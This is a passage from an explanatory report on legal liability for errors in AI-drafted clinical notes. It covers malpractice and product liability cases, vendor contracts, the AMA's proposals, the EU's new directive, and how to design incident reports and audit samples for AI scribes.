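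*Juno* is also weak as legal authority. A verdict in one county doesn't bind other courts, and because of the settlements, no appeals court explained what the law required. In *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (Birmingham Medical News, 2013), health lawyer Colin Luke cautions that the unusually bad facts limit how far the case applies to other transcription errors. He also warns, in a point that fits AI drafts well, that a doctor whose signature is added by mistake or with a simple keystroke will struggle to show that she didn't mean what the text says.

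### Why no malpractice case is public yet

In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer interviewed for the article, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". No malpractice filing with a court record appears to have become public since then.

The known lawsuits over AI scribes concern privacy. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) lists the claims against two Californian health systems under privacy, wiretapping and unfair competition laws. The allegation of false consent statements in the Sharp HealthCare case is closer to a claim about a wrong note, but the alleged injury is still to the patient's privacy, not his health.

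Malpractice cases take years. The verdict came more than four and a half years after Juno died. On the same schedule, a case over an injury in June 2025, when AI scribes were spreading quickly, would reach a verdict in early 2030. Most cases never reach a verdict because the parties settle out of court, which keeps the outcome out of the public record, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

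A case may also become public without anyone mentioning AI. *Juno* began as a claim about a medication error. Finkbohner looked for the source of the dose because 80 units seemed far too high, but when a note omits something, there is no strange number to prompt a search. The woman in the invented case might sue the hospital doctor for failing to restart her blood thinner, accept a settlement, and never learn that a scribe had drafted the note. If other courts follow the Washington ruling on access to scribe recordings, patients will find it harder to learn of a scribe's role before they sue.

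### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Without real verdicts, the best evidence comes from experiments in which people read an invented case and decide whether the doctor is liable. Two experiments used the same case, in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, which had more than 1,300 participants. AJMC (2026) gives exact figures for the second, which had 282.

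| Experiment | What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist then read it once | 74.7% |
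| 2026 | The radiologist read the scan before and after the AI flagged it | 52.9% |

These studies concern images, not notes. Participants judged the radiologist most harshly for overruling an AI that was right, whereas a doctor who signs a faulty draft has accepted an AI's mistake. The closest comparison is the version in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed. Participants were slightly more lenient in that version than when there was no AI. This offers doctors little reassurance, because the radiologist and the AI both failed to interpret a scan, but the family doctor was in the room when the patient said she had stopped her medicine, and jurors may expect the doctor to remember that.

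Information about error rates made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist, perhaps because it showed that even the AI misses bleeds. It could have the opposite effect in a case about notes. If an AI scribe is known to omit facts from many of its drafts, a patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor had good reason to check them.

The benefit of reading the scan twice may carry over more easily to AI-drafted documents. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A doctor could similarly write her own assessment and plan before opening the draft, which would leave a record of what she thought. This would take time, and nobody has tested whether jurors would give her credit for it.

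Other experiments have looked at treatment advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study with 1,202 US adults and a chemotherapy case, and got similar results. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants rated doctors who accepted the advice as more reasonable than those who rejected it (5.45 versus 4.74 on a seven-point scale). When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference too small to matter.

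A doctor who deletes a correct line from an AI draft might therefore face a harsher jury than one who never saw the line. But this is a guess, because the participants judged a treatment decision and not the editing of a note. The experiments also can't reproduce a trial, where jurors hear from opposing experts and then argue with each other.

### What malpractice insurers advise

Malpractice insurers want to prevent errors and to win the claims that follow, and most of their advice serves both aims. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas insurer TMLT, recommends that doctors set aside time each day to review drafts, that clinics repeat staff training when the software changes, and that record systems prompt doctors to confirm medications, doses and allergies. It also discourages automatic signatures. A doctor who finds an error after signing should add a dated correction and leave the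 original text legible, which also preserves the evidence. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* (2026) separates the organization's responsibilities from the practitioner's, which is useful because either could be negligent without the other.

Advice about recordings serves the defense more than the patient. In *Always On*, written for the insurer ProAssurance, Byrne (2025) warns that a patient's lawyer will be able to obtain any recording the system keeps. Even a minor difference between the recording and the note could cast doubt on the whole record and suggest that the doctor never checked it. *The hidden liability of ambient AI*, in Becker's ASC Review, quotes a physician, Dr. Daniels, who imagines a lawyer finding one absurd AI error in a note and asking what else in it is untrue.

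Byrne therefore sees little reason to keep the audio once an accurate note is in the chart, and recommends that the clinic write a deletion policy and follow it consistently. The clinic would then also delete recordings that could have cleared a careful doctor.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

A lawsuit can uncover facts that a hospital review would probably never reach, because lawyers can compel outsiders to produce documents and testify. In *Juno*, Finkbohner spent four years tracing the transcript through a chain of contractors. He took 47 depositions from people in eight states and sent investigators to India to find the two transcriptionists. Former employees of the US transcription company testified about the poor quality of the work. Staff there had complained to their supervisors, and one with more than 25 years' experience was fired after complaining. For an AI draft, lawyers could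 use the same powers to obtain the vendor's error tests, earlier complaints from other hospitals and the version history, if those records still exist.

Other hospitals may learn little from a case that settles confidentially, and they learn late even when a case goes to trial. Luke reports that the family's lawyer alleged Thomas Hospital kept using the transcription company for at least a couple of years after Juno's death.

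The cases that reach a lawyer are also a poor sample of the errors. Few lawyers would spend four years on a minor injury, however often the same error occurs. If a careful doctor would also have missed an omission, the patient may have no claim against the doctor who missed it, even though other clinics need to know about it. When a pharmacist catches a false instruction to continue tacrolimus, the patient has no injury to sue over, so no court will examine why the scribe wrote it.

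## Judging a claim against the developer, and reading the contract

If a careful doctor would also have missed the omission in an AI draft, the injured patient has a weak claim against her doctor and may sue the software's developer instead. She could allege ordinary negligence, meaning that the company was careless, or product liability, meaning that a defective product injured her. No US court appears to have decided such a claim against a developer over a clinical document.

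### Whether the software is a product

US product liability law developed around physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, defines a product as tangible personal property but lets courts include other things that people buy and use in a similar way. Mello writes in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that one obstacle for patients is uncertainty about whether courts will accept AI as a product.

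A claim based on text faces a further problem because courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product.

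An AI-drafted medication list consists of words, but the next doctor uses it much as a pilot uses a chart. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. A patient would therefore do better to argue that an AI scribe lacks a check on medication changes than to argue that one sentence in her note is a defective product.

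Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, as the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Software that only drafts documents is usually not a device, so its developer can't use this defense against an injured patient.

### What counts as a defect when the text varies

Courts recognize three kinds of defect. The table applies them to the hypothetical case in which the note wrongly listed a blood thinner as a current medication.

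| Defect | What the patient could argue | What the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: the item departs from its intended design | The scribe was meant to record medication changes, and this draft omitted one | Every customer had the same software, and it ran as designed |
| Design: a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk | The software could have asked the doctor to confirm each medication change | The extra step would interrupt doctors and catch few errors |
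| Warning: the company didn't adequately warn of a known risk | The company knew that drafts omit stopped medicines but warned only that "errors may occur" | The doctor already knew that she had to check the draft |

The design argument is probably the most promising, but many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble proposing one, partly because they may not be able to find out how the product works.

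Testing the software could help, but its output varies from run to run, so an expert has to run the same transcript many times and compare the error rate with that of a safer design.

Suppose the original version omits the stopped blood thinner in 8 of every 100 runs, and a version that checks for medication changes omits it in 2. Using the excess fraction from the comparison of AI and human notes, the chance that the safer version would have prevented the error is at least:

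(8 − 2) / 8 = 75%

That would satisfy a court that asks whether the safer design would more likely than not have helped. If the safer version still omitted the drug in 5 runs, the minimum would be 3/8, or 37.5%, and the patient would need other evidence. To do any of this, an expert needs the transcript and the original software version, which the vendor may no longer have.

The developer could also argue that a human might have made the same mistake. Mello asks whether an injury would have been avoided in areas where clinicians with AI outperform those without it. The answer depends on whether the court compares the AI draft with a correct note or with the note the doctor would have written without AI.

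### The doctor between the developer and the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. Courts have extended the rule to many medical devices, and the developer of an AI scribe would probably ask them to extend it to software.

The rule fits AI drafts badly. It assumes the doctor knows the risks of a drug and can weigh them for each patient, but a doctor can't weigh a fact if she doesn't know the draft left it out. The hospital doctor who relied on the note in the invented case wasn't the developer's customer and never received its warnings. The rule mainly concerns warnings, so it is a weaker defense against a claim that the design was unsafe.

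The developer could argue more broadly that it owes the patient no duty because a clinician makes the final decision. It could also argue that the clinician's failure to check the draft broke the chain of causation. Courts usually reject the second argument when the failure was foreseeable, and a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable after a simulation in which most physicians missed each planted error.

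### The Alabama decision on heart-screening software

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered a developer's responsibility in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (No. SC-2022-0847, published on Justia). Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

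The clinic used a screening program of up to 31 tests under a license from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software produced a report marking each result as normal or abnormal.

Sampson's report listed the ultrasound measurements of his left ventricle as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he didn't believe HeartWise had received the images, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and an autopsy found a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

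His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | HeartWise won | The alleged mistakes were the doctors' responsibility, and no evidence showed a mistake in HeartWise's own work |
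| Fraud by HeartWise | Claim revived | A jury could find that Sampson relied on HeartWise's website when he chose the clinic |
| Fraud by the clinic | Clinic won | No evidence showed that the advertising in its waiting room changed his decision |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Claim revived | They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it |

Sampson's widow argued that HeartWise owed patients a duty of care because it knew clinics would rely on its reports. The court accepted that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But under the license, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care." HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and supplying accurate software protocols. The complaint instead accused it of misreading tests, missing the diagnosis and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist.

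The widow's experts did not help her case against HeartWise. Her cardiologist testified that the program was built for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old man. On appeal, she argued that the program was badly designed, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not said so.

The license helped the developer, HeartWise, by showing which tasks were its own, and proof of a mistake in one of those tasks could have changed the result. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives only part of the court's reasoning when it reports that HeartWise escaped liability because the license left final medical decisions to doctors.

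This distinction could help a patient harmed by an AI draft. The software's task is to compose the text, so writing "continue" instead of "stop" is closer to entering a wrong number than to misreading a scan. The vendor would reply that its terms make the clinician responsible for the accuracy of the text as well. A patient's lawyer should therefore allege from the start that the software produced a false record and that its design was defective, and find experts who will support both claims.

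The fraud ruling is less useful for AI-drafted documents, because few patients choose a clinic for its scribe or read the vendor's advertising. A hospital that bought a scribe because of false accuracy figures would have a better argument that it was misled. The court also did not rule on any product liability claim, or on whether HeartWise's advertising was false or caused the death.

The Alabama Supreme Court later allowed a plaintiff to bring product liability and warranty claims against a hospital, but held that the state's medical standard of care applies to those claims. A patient in Alabama therefore can't avoid proving substandard care by suing the hospital as the supplier of a defective AI scribe.

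### How the contract moves the loss

The contract between a hospital and a vendor can determine which of them bears the cost of compensating a patient, but it generally can't stop her from suing either of them, because she never agreed to it.

| Term | Effect | What the hospital should check |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity clause | One party agrees to bear the other's losses | Which party gets the protection, and whether it includes patient injuries |
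| Liability cap | Limits what one party can owe the other, often to a year's fees | Whether the cap also applies to the indemnity |
| Disclaimer | The vendor declines to promise accuracy and tells clinicians to check everything | Whether it contradicts the vendor's advertising |
| Insurance clause | A party has to carry a set amount of insurance | Whether the policy excludes AI or patient injury |

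KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, argues that vendors' terms leave clinicians with all the risk from a model's mistakes, and that disclaiming all responsibility was acceptable for scheduling software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. Hospitals rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so it is hard to tell how common such terms are.

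Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the hospital, which employs the doctor. Suppose also that state law lets the patient collect the whole amount from either of them, and she collects it from the hospital. The next table shows who bears the loss after the hospital and vendor settle accounts with each other.

| Contract | Hospital bears | Vendor bears |
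|---|---|---|
| No term on patient injury and no cap | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital, with no cap | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital, with a $300,000 cap | $1,700,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor, with no cap | $2,000,000 | $0 |

If the cap applies to everything the vendor owes the hospital, including the vendor's share of the fault, the capped indemnity leaves the hospital $900,000 worse off than a contract that doesn't mention patient injury. A hospital lawyer who saw the word "indemnify" but didn't read the cap could mistakenly think the contract protects the hospital. If the patient had collected the vendor's 60% directly from the vendor, the cap would not have reduced her payment.

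A cap is especially valuable to a vendor whose product repeats an error. Suppose an update leads to five injuries and five $2 million judgments in the same year, and the cap covers all of that year's claims combined. The vendor would owe the hospital $300,000 of the $10 million, or 3%. The contract would give it little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the injuries, although it could still lose customers or face claims from patients.

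Even an uncapped indemnity is limited by what the vendor can pay. If the vendor is a start-up with $500,000 and no insurance for patient injuries, the hospital would still bear $1.5 million of the original judgment. Mello therefore advises hospitals to ask that the vendor carry adequate insurance as well as indemnify them. She also advises asking for an agreement that the disclaimers in the vendor's terms of use won't apply. She thinks hospitals can bargain for these terms because it is a buyer's market.

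A family doctor who accepts a vendor's standard terms online has much less bargaining power. If those terms require her to indemnify the vendor, she should ask her malpractice insurer whether it would pay, because many policies exclude liability that a doctor has taken on only by contract.

Contracts can also make a lawsuit slower and more expensive. Cohen warns that the parties may blame each other, and that indemnity agreements can lead to further litigation between them.

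### What the American Medical Association proposes

The AMA wants to change both the contracts and the law. On October 29, 2026, it published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Because doctors don't control much of how AI is built and introduced, the AMA argues, nobody can expect them to prevent it from harming patients. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

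In November, the AMA adopted a policy calling for federal and state legislation. Bettelheim describes what it would mean for each group.

| Group | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended |
| Developers and vendors | Responsibility for harm from their products, adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of limitations and performance data |
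| Hospitals, health systems and insurers | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product |

The AMA has taken a similar position for some time. It supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors in its response to the federal government's 2025 AI plan. Law360 reports an earlier dispute between the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld said the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable, and called for "shared liability" instead. Cohen was also surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

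For AI drafts, much would depend on what "used as intended" means. Vendors intend clinicians to read and correct each draft, so a doctor who signed without reading would probably get no protection. A doctor who read carefully but missed an omission might be protected, but she would need evidence of her review, so doctors have reason to want edit histories and signing logs kept.

The AMA's case is strongest when a doctor can't check what the software received. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation that relies on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A discharge summary drafted from a long chart can have the same problem. The case is weaker for a visit note, because the doctor was at the visit.

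Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally agree developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, because users can't easily see the flaws in a "black box." This monitoring would also reduce the hospitals' burden. Hospitals have more reason to oppose the AMA on mandatory tools, since a hospital that requires its doctors to use a particular scribe could have to pay for the scribe's errors.

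Developers could make the argument HeartWise made to the Alabama court, which compared its program to an X-ray that a doctor orders, interprets and acts on. The comparison suits a list of measurements better than a note, because software that drafts a note also selects which of the patient's statements to include. AdvaMed, the trade group for medical device makers, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Its position concerns regulation more than lawsuits, but the monitoring it wants to limit could produce evidence for both.

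Patients' lawyers would probably welcome the AMA's proposals on developers' responsibility, insurance and disclosure. The widow's lawyers in Alabama similarly argued that a company should answer to patients for mistakes in its reports if it knows doctors will rely on them. But trial lawyers have long opposed laws that shield doctors from lawsuits, and they have a good reason to oppose this one. If a law protected the doctor in the $2 million example, and the hospital's 40% rested entirely on the doctor's mistake, the patient could lose $800,000. If a court also decided that the scribe was not a product and that its developer owed the patient no duty, the patient could receive nothing.

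Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may be the trend in cases about other kinds of AI, but it is too early to say so about clinical documents. Lawmakers who want to protect careful doctors should first make sure that injured patients have a workable claim against someone else.

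### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products. However, an update that substantially modifies a product can count as placing a new one on the market, so a major change of model in 2027 could bring a scribe from 2025 under the new rules.

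| Question | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unsettled, and depends on the state | Yes, including software that customers use over the internet |
| What is a defect? | Often requires a safer alternative design | A lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires |
| Can a doctor's mistake reduce what the developer owes the patient? | Yes, in many states | No |
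| Can a contract with the hospital limit what the developer owes the patient? | Generally no | No |

The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

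- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The developer of an AI scribe, for example, might produce the transcript to show that the patient never mentioned stopping her blood thinner.

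The company that supplied the underlying language model can also be liable if its model was a defective component of the scribe. This could help a patient if the scribe vendor is too small to pay. She can still bring claims under national law against the doctor and the hospital for careless treatment.

Under the directive, software is a product but information is not, which creates an uncertainty like the one in the American dispute over mushrooms and charts. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A scribe developer might argue that a false note is also just bad information. The patient would have a good reply, that she is suing over the software that wrote the note, but no court has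 yet applied the new directive to such a case.

The disclosure rule also covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. If a vendor deleted the transcript on its normal schedule before anyone complained, it has nothing to hand over, and it is unclear whether a court could hold the deletion against the vendor. The patient might then have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, using whatever the clinic had kept.

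## Writing an incident record that others can learn from

Lawsuits, hospital reviews and device reports seldom help other hospitals find out whether their own AI drafts contain the same fault. An incident record written for that purpose has to let a reader at another hospital recognize the same failure, judge how often it occurs, and act on it.

### The fields

Published schemes cover part of what others need to learn from an incident record. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) describes a minimum set of information for any incident, made up of coded fields and free text. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), the Patient Safety Authority, which collects incident reports in Pennsylvania for the state, advises staff to write "AI" in the event description, name the software, and give the context, contributing factors and outcome.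 *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a report about an AI scribe include the clinician's comments, the scribe's text and the edit history.

The table combines these elements with some new ones. "Proposed" marks an addition to the published schemes.

| Field | What to enter | What a reader elsewhere can do with it | Origin |
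|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | Visit note, discharge summary, referral letter, chart summary or reply to a patient | Check the same kind of document | Proposed |
| Product and version | Product, model version, template and date of the draft | Find out whether they use the same software | Product name from the Patient Safety Authority, the rest proposed |
| Inputs | Audio, typed text or chart data, and the language, number of speakers and any interpreter | Look for the same conditions | Proposed |
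| Error class | Omission, addition, wrong output, or irrelevant or misplaced text | Count it with similar errors | Hose and colleagues' classification |
| Passage | The words as spoken, drafted and signed | Search for similar wording and see which stage failed | Draft and edits from Dai and colleagues, spoken words proposed |
| Reliance | Who acted on the signed text, and how | Find out who else might act on such an error | Proposed |
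| Detection | Who caught the error, and who else could have | Decide where to add a check | WHO, with missed chances proposed |
| Degree of harm | The effect on the patient, including none | Decide how urgently to act | WHO |
| Confidence | How likely it is that the draft contributed, and why | Decide how much weight to give the case | Proposed |
| Documents produced | How many documents the same version drafted in the period | Estimate a rate | Proposed |

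Staff will often have to leave the version blank and record only the date, as Fox and colleagues did. A date is a poor substitute, but a vendor with a release history can match it to a version.

The product name matters because some faults are specific to one product. In Fox's audit, all 53 findings in the group about dropped diagnoses came from the same scribe. If a record mentioned only "an AI scribe", other vendors' customers would look for a fault their software may not have.

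Readers need the number of documents to turn a count of errors into a rate. Six errors in 3,000 notes is 1 in 500, while six in 60,000 is 1 in 10,000. If the errors come from staff reports, both are minimum rates, because clinicians report few of the errors they notice. Hospitals also need to avoid counting the same error twice. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, and all 18 findings in one group, about illnesses assigned to the wrong relative, came from a single consultation.

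The harm field should describe what happened instead of relying on the label "near miss". WHO uses the term only for incidents that did not reach the patient, but other definitions include errors that reached the patient without effect.

### The tacrolimus example as a record

In one version of the tacrolimus example, the pharmacist relied on the false line. Staff would probably file a one-line report such as "Medication error: tacrolimus not stopped, pharmacist approved refill, kidney function worse." The table compares that report with a full record. The details are invented, except for the decision to stop the drug and the line "Continue tacrolimus".

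| Field | One-line report | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | Not stated | Visit note from a rheumatology follow-up |
| Product and version | Not stated | Scribe X, version 4.2, specialist template, drafted in March |
| Inputs | Not stated | Audio of one clinician and one patient speaking English, with no chart data |
| Error class | "Medication error" | Wrong output. The transcript was correct, but the draft reversed the decision |
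| Passage | "Tacrolimus not stopped" | The clinician said "we'll stop the tacrolimus today". The draft and the signed record both read "Continue tacrolimus" |
| Reliance | "Pharmacist approved refill" | Nine days later, a pharmacist read the note, approved a refill and told the patient to carry on |
| Detection | Not stated | A blood test on day 20 led to the discovery. The clinician could have caught the error at signing, and the pharmacist by asking the patient |
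| Degree of harm | "Kidney function worse" | A temporary decline in kidney function that needed treatment |
| Confidence | Not stated | High that the line led to the refill. Moderate that the extra days on the drug harmed her kidneys, because she was also dehydrated |
| Documents produced | Not stated | 12,000 notes from this version in three months, with no systematic search yet for similar errors |

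Someone at another hospital who read only the short report would probably remind pharmacists to be careful with refills. They would have no reason to look at their AI scribe.

With the full record, they could check whether they use Scribe X, then search signed notes for "continue" next to any drug that a clinician cancelled in the order system the same day. This search needs no transcripts and would give a rough first estimate of how common the error is. It would miss cases like this one, in which the clinician forgot to cancel the prescription, but the same fault should also appear in notes where clinicians remembered.

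The exact words also help readers tell whether two cases involve the same fault. Maxim Topaz described a similar error to Medical Economics, in which a patient reports stopping a medicine and the note lists it as a new prescription. A one-line report of either case might read "wrong medication in note".

Someone has to copy the spoken words into the incident record early. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days, so a blood test that reveals an error on day 40 could come too late. In that case, the field should read "deleted before review" rather than be left blank, so readers know that nobody could check the transcript.

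### When to file a record

A hospital could ask staff to report every event in which AI was involved, or only those in which they suspect AI caused a problem. CMS's *2026 PFS Final Rule QCDR and Qualified Registries Fact Sheet* lists Medicare's credit for adding an AI field among the new activities for 2026. The credit uses the narrower idea of "AI-attributable events". The activity's text, reproduced by MDinteractive, extends this to any electronic tool "used to support clinical decision making". A clinic could wrongly conclude that its AI scribe falls outside the definition because it only writes notes.

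Staff are poorly placed to judge causation when they file a report. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. When asked if they had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. If so many specialists are unsure, a nurse filing a report at the end of a shift is unlikely to do better.

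Duke Health separates the two judgments. Its AI governance director said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that Duke is adding a flag for staff to mark that AI was involved, and that clinicians who understand AI help to review the incident. The flag needs a follow-up question about what the AI did, because a count of AI involvement alone would mix successes with failures. In most of the Pennsylvania reports that the Patient Safety Authority examined, AI had helped to prevent or detect a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed.

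A very low threshold would produce too many full records. Essex LMC told British general practices to use the national Yellow Card scheme every time a medical device "gets something wrong". Under the same rule, a hospital that produces 10,000 AI drafts a month would have to file 3,130 reports at the 31.3% error rate in Fox's audit. If it reported only errors that physicians considered serious, it would still file 530 at the 5.3% rate from the Davis pilot.

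A better rule would have three levels:

- Every incident form asks whether AI drafted any document involved, and the record system fills in the answer where it can.
- Clinicians can flag an error they correct in a draft with one click, and the software saves the original and corrected text.
- Trained reviewers complete the full record when a serious error gets past the signature, or when several flags suggest the same fault.

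This would keep near misses in the system without asking a doctor to write a long report on each one. An unrelated case from the Patient Safety Authority shows why near misses are worth recording. A nurse in Pennsylvania noticed that her pager wasn't receiving heart alarms, tested her colleagues' pagers, and found that none of them worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but the other units hadn't noticed. Similarly, one wrong draft should prompt someone to check other drafts from the same product.

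### Voluntary or mandatory, named or anonymous

Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* favors voluntary reporting. This suits individual staff, who are more likely to be candid if they don't fear punishment. WHO says staff also need to take part in the follow-up and see it reduce risks.

Voluntary reporting lets a hospital or vendor stay silent about an embarrassing problem. But a legal duty to report doesn't help if nobody recognizes that AI contributed. Pennsylvania law requires hospitals to report serious events and near misses, yet the Patient Safety Authority found very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. The best arrangement is probably voluntary reporting by staff, combined with a duty on hospitals and vendors to report serious confirmed faults and the results of regular audits. An organization can meet that duty without waiting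 for a clinician to suspect a fault.

Reports should be confidential but not anonymous. The recipient may need to ask the reporter for the draft before the vendor deletes it, and reviewers need to know when many reports come from one person. If the UCSF comments had been anonymous, Dai and colleagues could have mistaken one specialist's many complaints about sleep medicine for a general weakness of the product. A code in place of the reporter's name would be enough, as long as someone trusted can match it to the reporter.

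### Codes or free text

Codes make it possible to count errors across hospitals, but staff often leave them blank. Westat's *Health IT PSO Analysis Final Report* (2014) examined two large collections of safety reports. In the one held by ECRI, only 4% of events had an answer to the questions about health information technology. AHRQ (2012) had added such questions to the device form in its national reporting formats, so a lack of fields does not fully explain the missing answers.

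Codes also fail when an error is new. One draft recorded that a splint had been applied even though the clinician had rejected it, and Fox and colleagues found no published class for this error. Free text can preserve such cases, but it takes more work to analyze. When Dai and colleagues first used software to group the 467 UCSF comments by topic, the software left 148 ungrouped, although many of these clearly described safety problems. They got clearer groups after removing unrelated comments and repeating the analysis.

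The record should use a few codes that software can mostly fill in, plus the quoted passage and a short account of what happened. Harm and potential harm need written definitions. Fox and colleagues rated the importance of 44 invented calendar dates in two ways. An AI review panel rated 2 as highly important, while 12 fell into the most serious category of a separate clinical scale. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but two hospitals that used different scales couldn't compare their figures.

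### How many notes to check

Staff reports can reveal a fault, but a hospital needs to check a random sample of notes against their transcripts to estimate how common it is. NHS England recommends regular audits and advises organizations to collect and analyze their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

Suppose an AI scribe omits a stopped medicine in 1 of every 500 notes. If errors occur independently and the reviewer catches all of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n notes is:

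1 − (499/500)^n

The next table gives the number of notes needed for different purposes.

| Aim | Notes to check |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance of finding at least one error | 347 |
| An 80% chance | 804 |
| A 95% chance | 1,497 |
| An estimate of the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence | About 7,700 |

With a fault this rare, a hospital that checks 100 notes has an 82% chance of finding no errors, so it learns little if it finds none. Checking 1,497 notes at five minutes each would take about 125 hours. There are three ways to reduce that work.

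Hospitals can pool their samples. If ten hospitals each check 150 notes, each has a 26% chance of finding the error, but together they have a 95% chance. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same product and version, and report how many notes they checked as well as what they found.

**Reviewers can check the notes most at risk.** Suppose an error occurs in 1 in 500 notes overall, but only when a clinician stops or changes a drug, which happens in one-fifth of visits. The rate among those notes would be 1 in 100, and checking 299 of them would give a 95% chance of finding a case. Reviewers should identify these visits from orders and transcripts, because the notes themselves may omit the change. Reviewers can use an incident report to choose which notes to check, even if it can't establish a rate.

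Software can check the notes first. The most sensitive AI checker in the companion study to Fox's audit caught 36.9% of notes with a planted omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. If it performed equally well on real notes, it would have to check 4,058 to have a 95% chance of flagging a real case. It would flag about 254 notes, nearly all of them false alarms, which a person could review in about 21 hours. Checking 1,497 notes by hand would take six times as long.

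None of these methods would reveal a remark missing from both the note and the transcript, so reviewers should also compare some notes with the audio. They need to do this every week or so, before the vendor deletes the recordings. They should agree in advance on what counts as an error, since Fox's results changed a lot with the reviewers' instructions.

### Turning records into action

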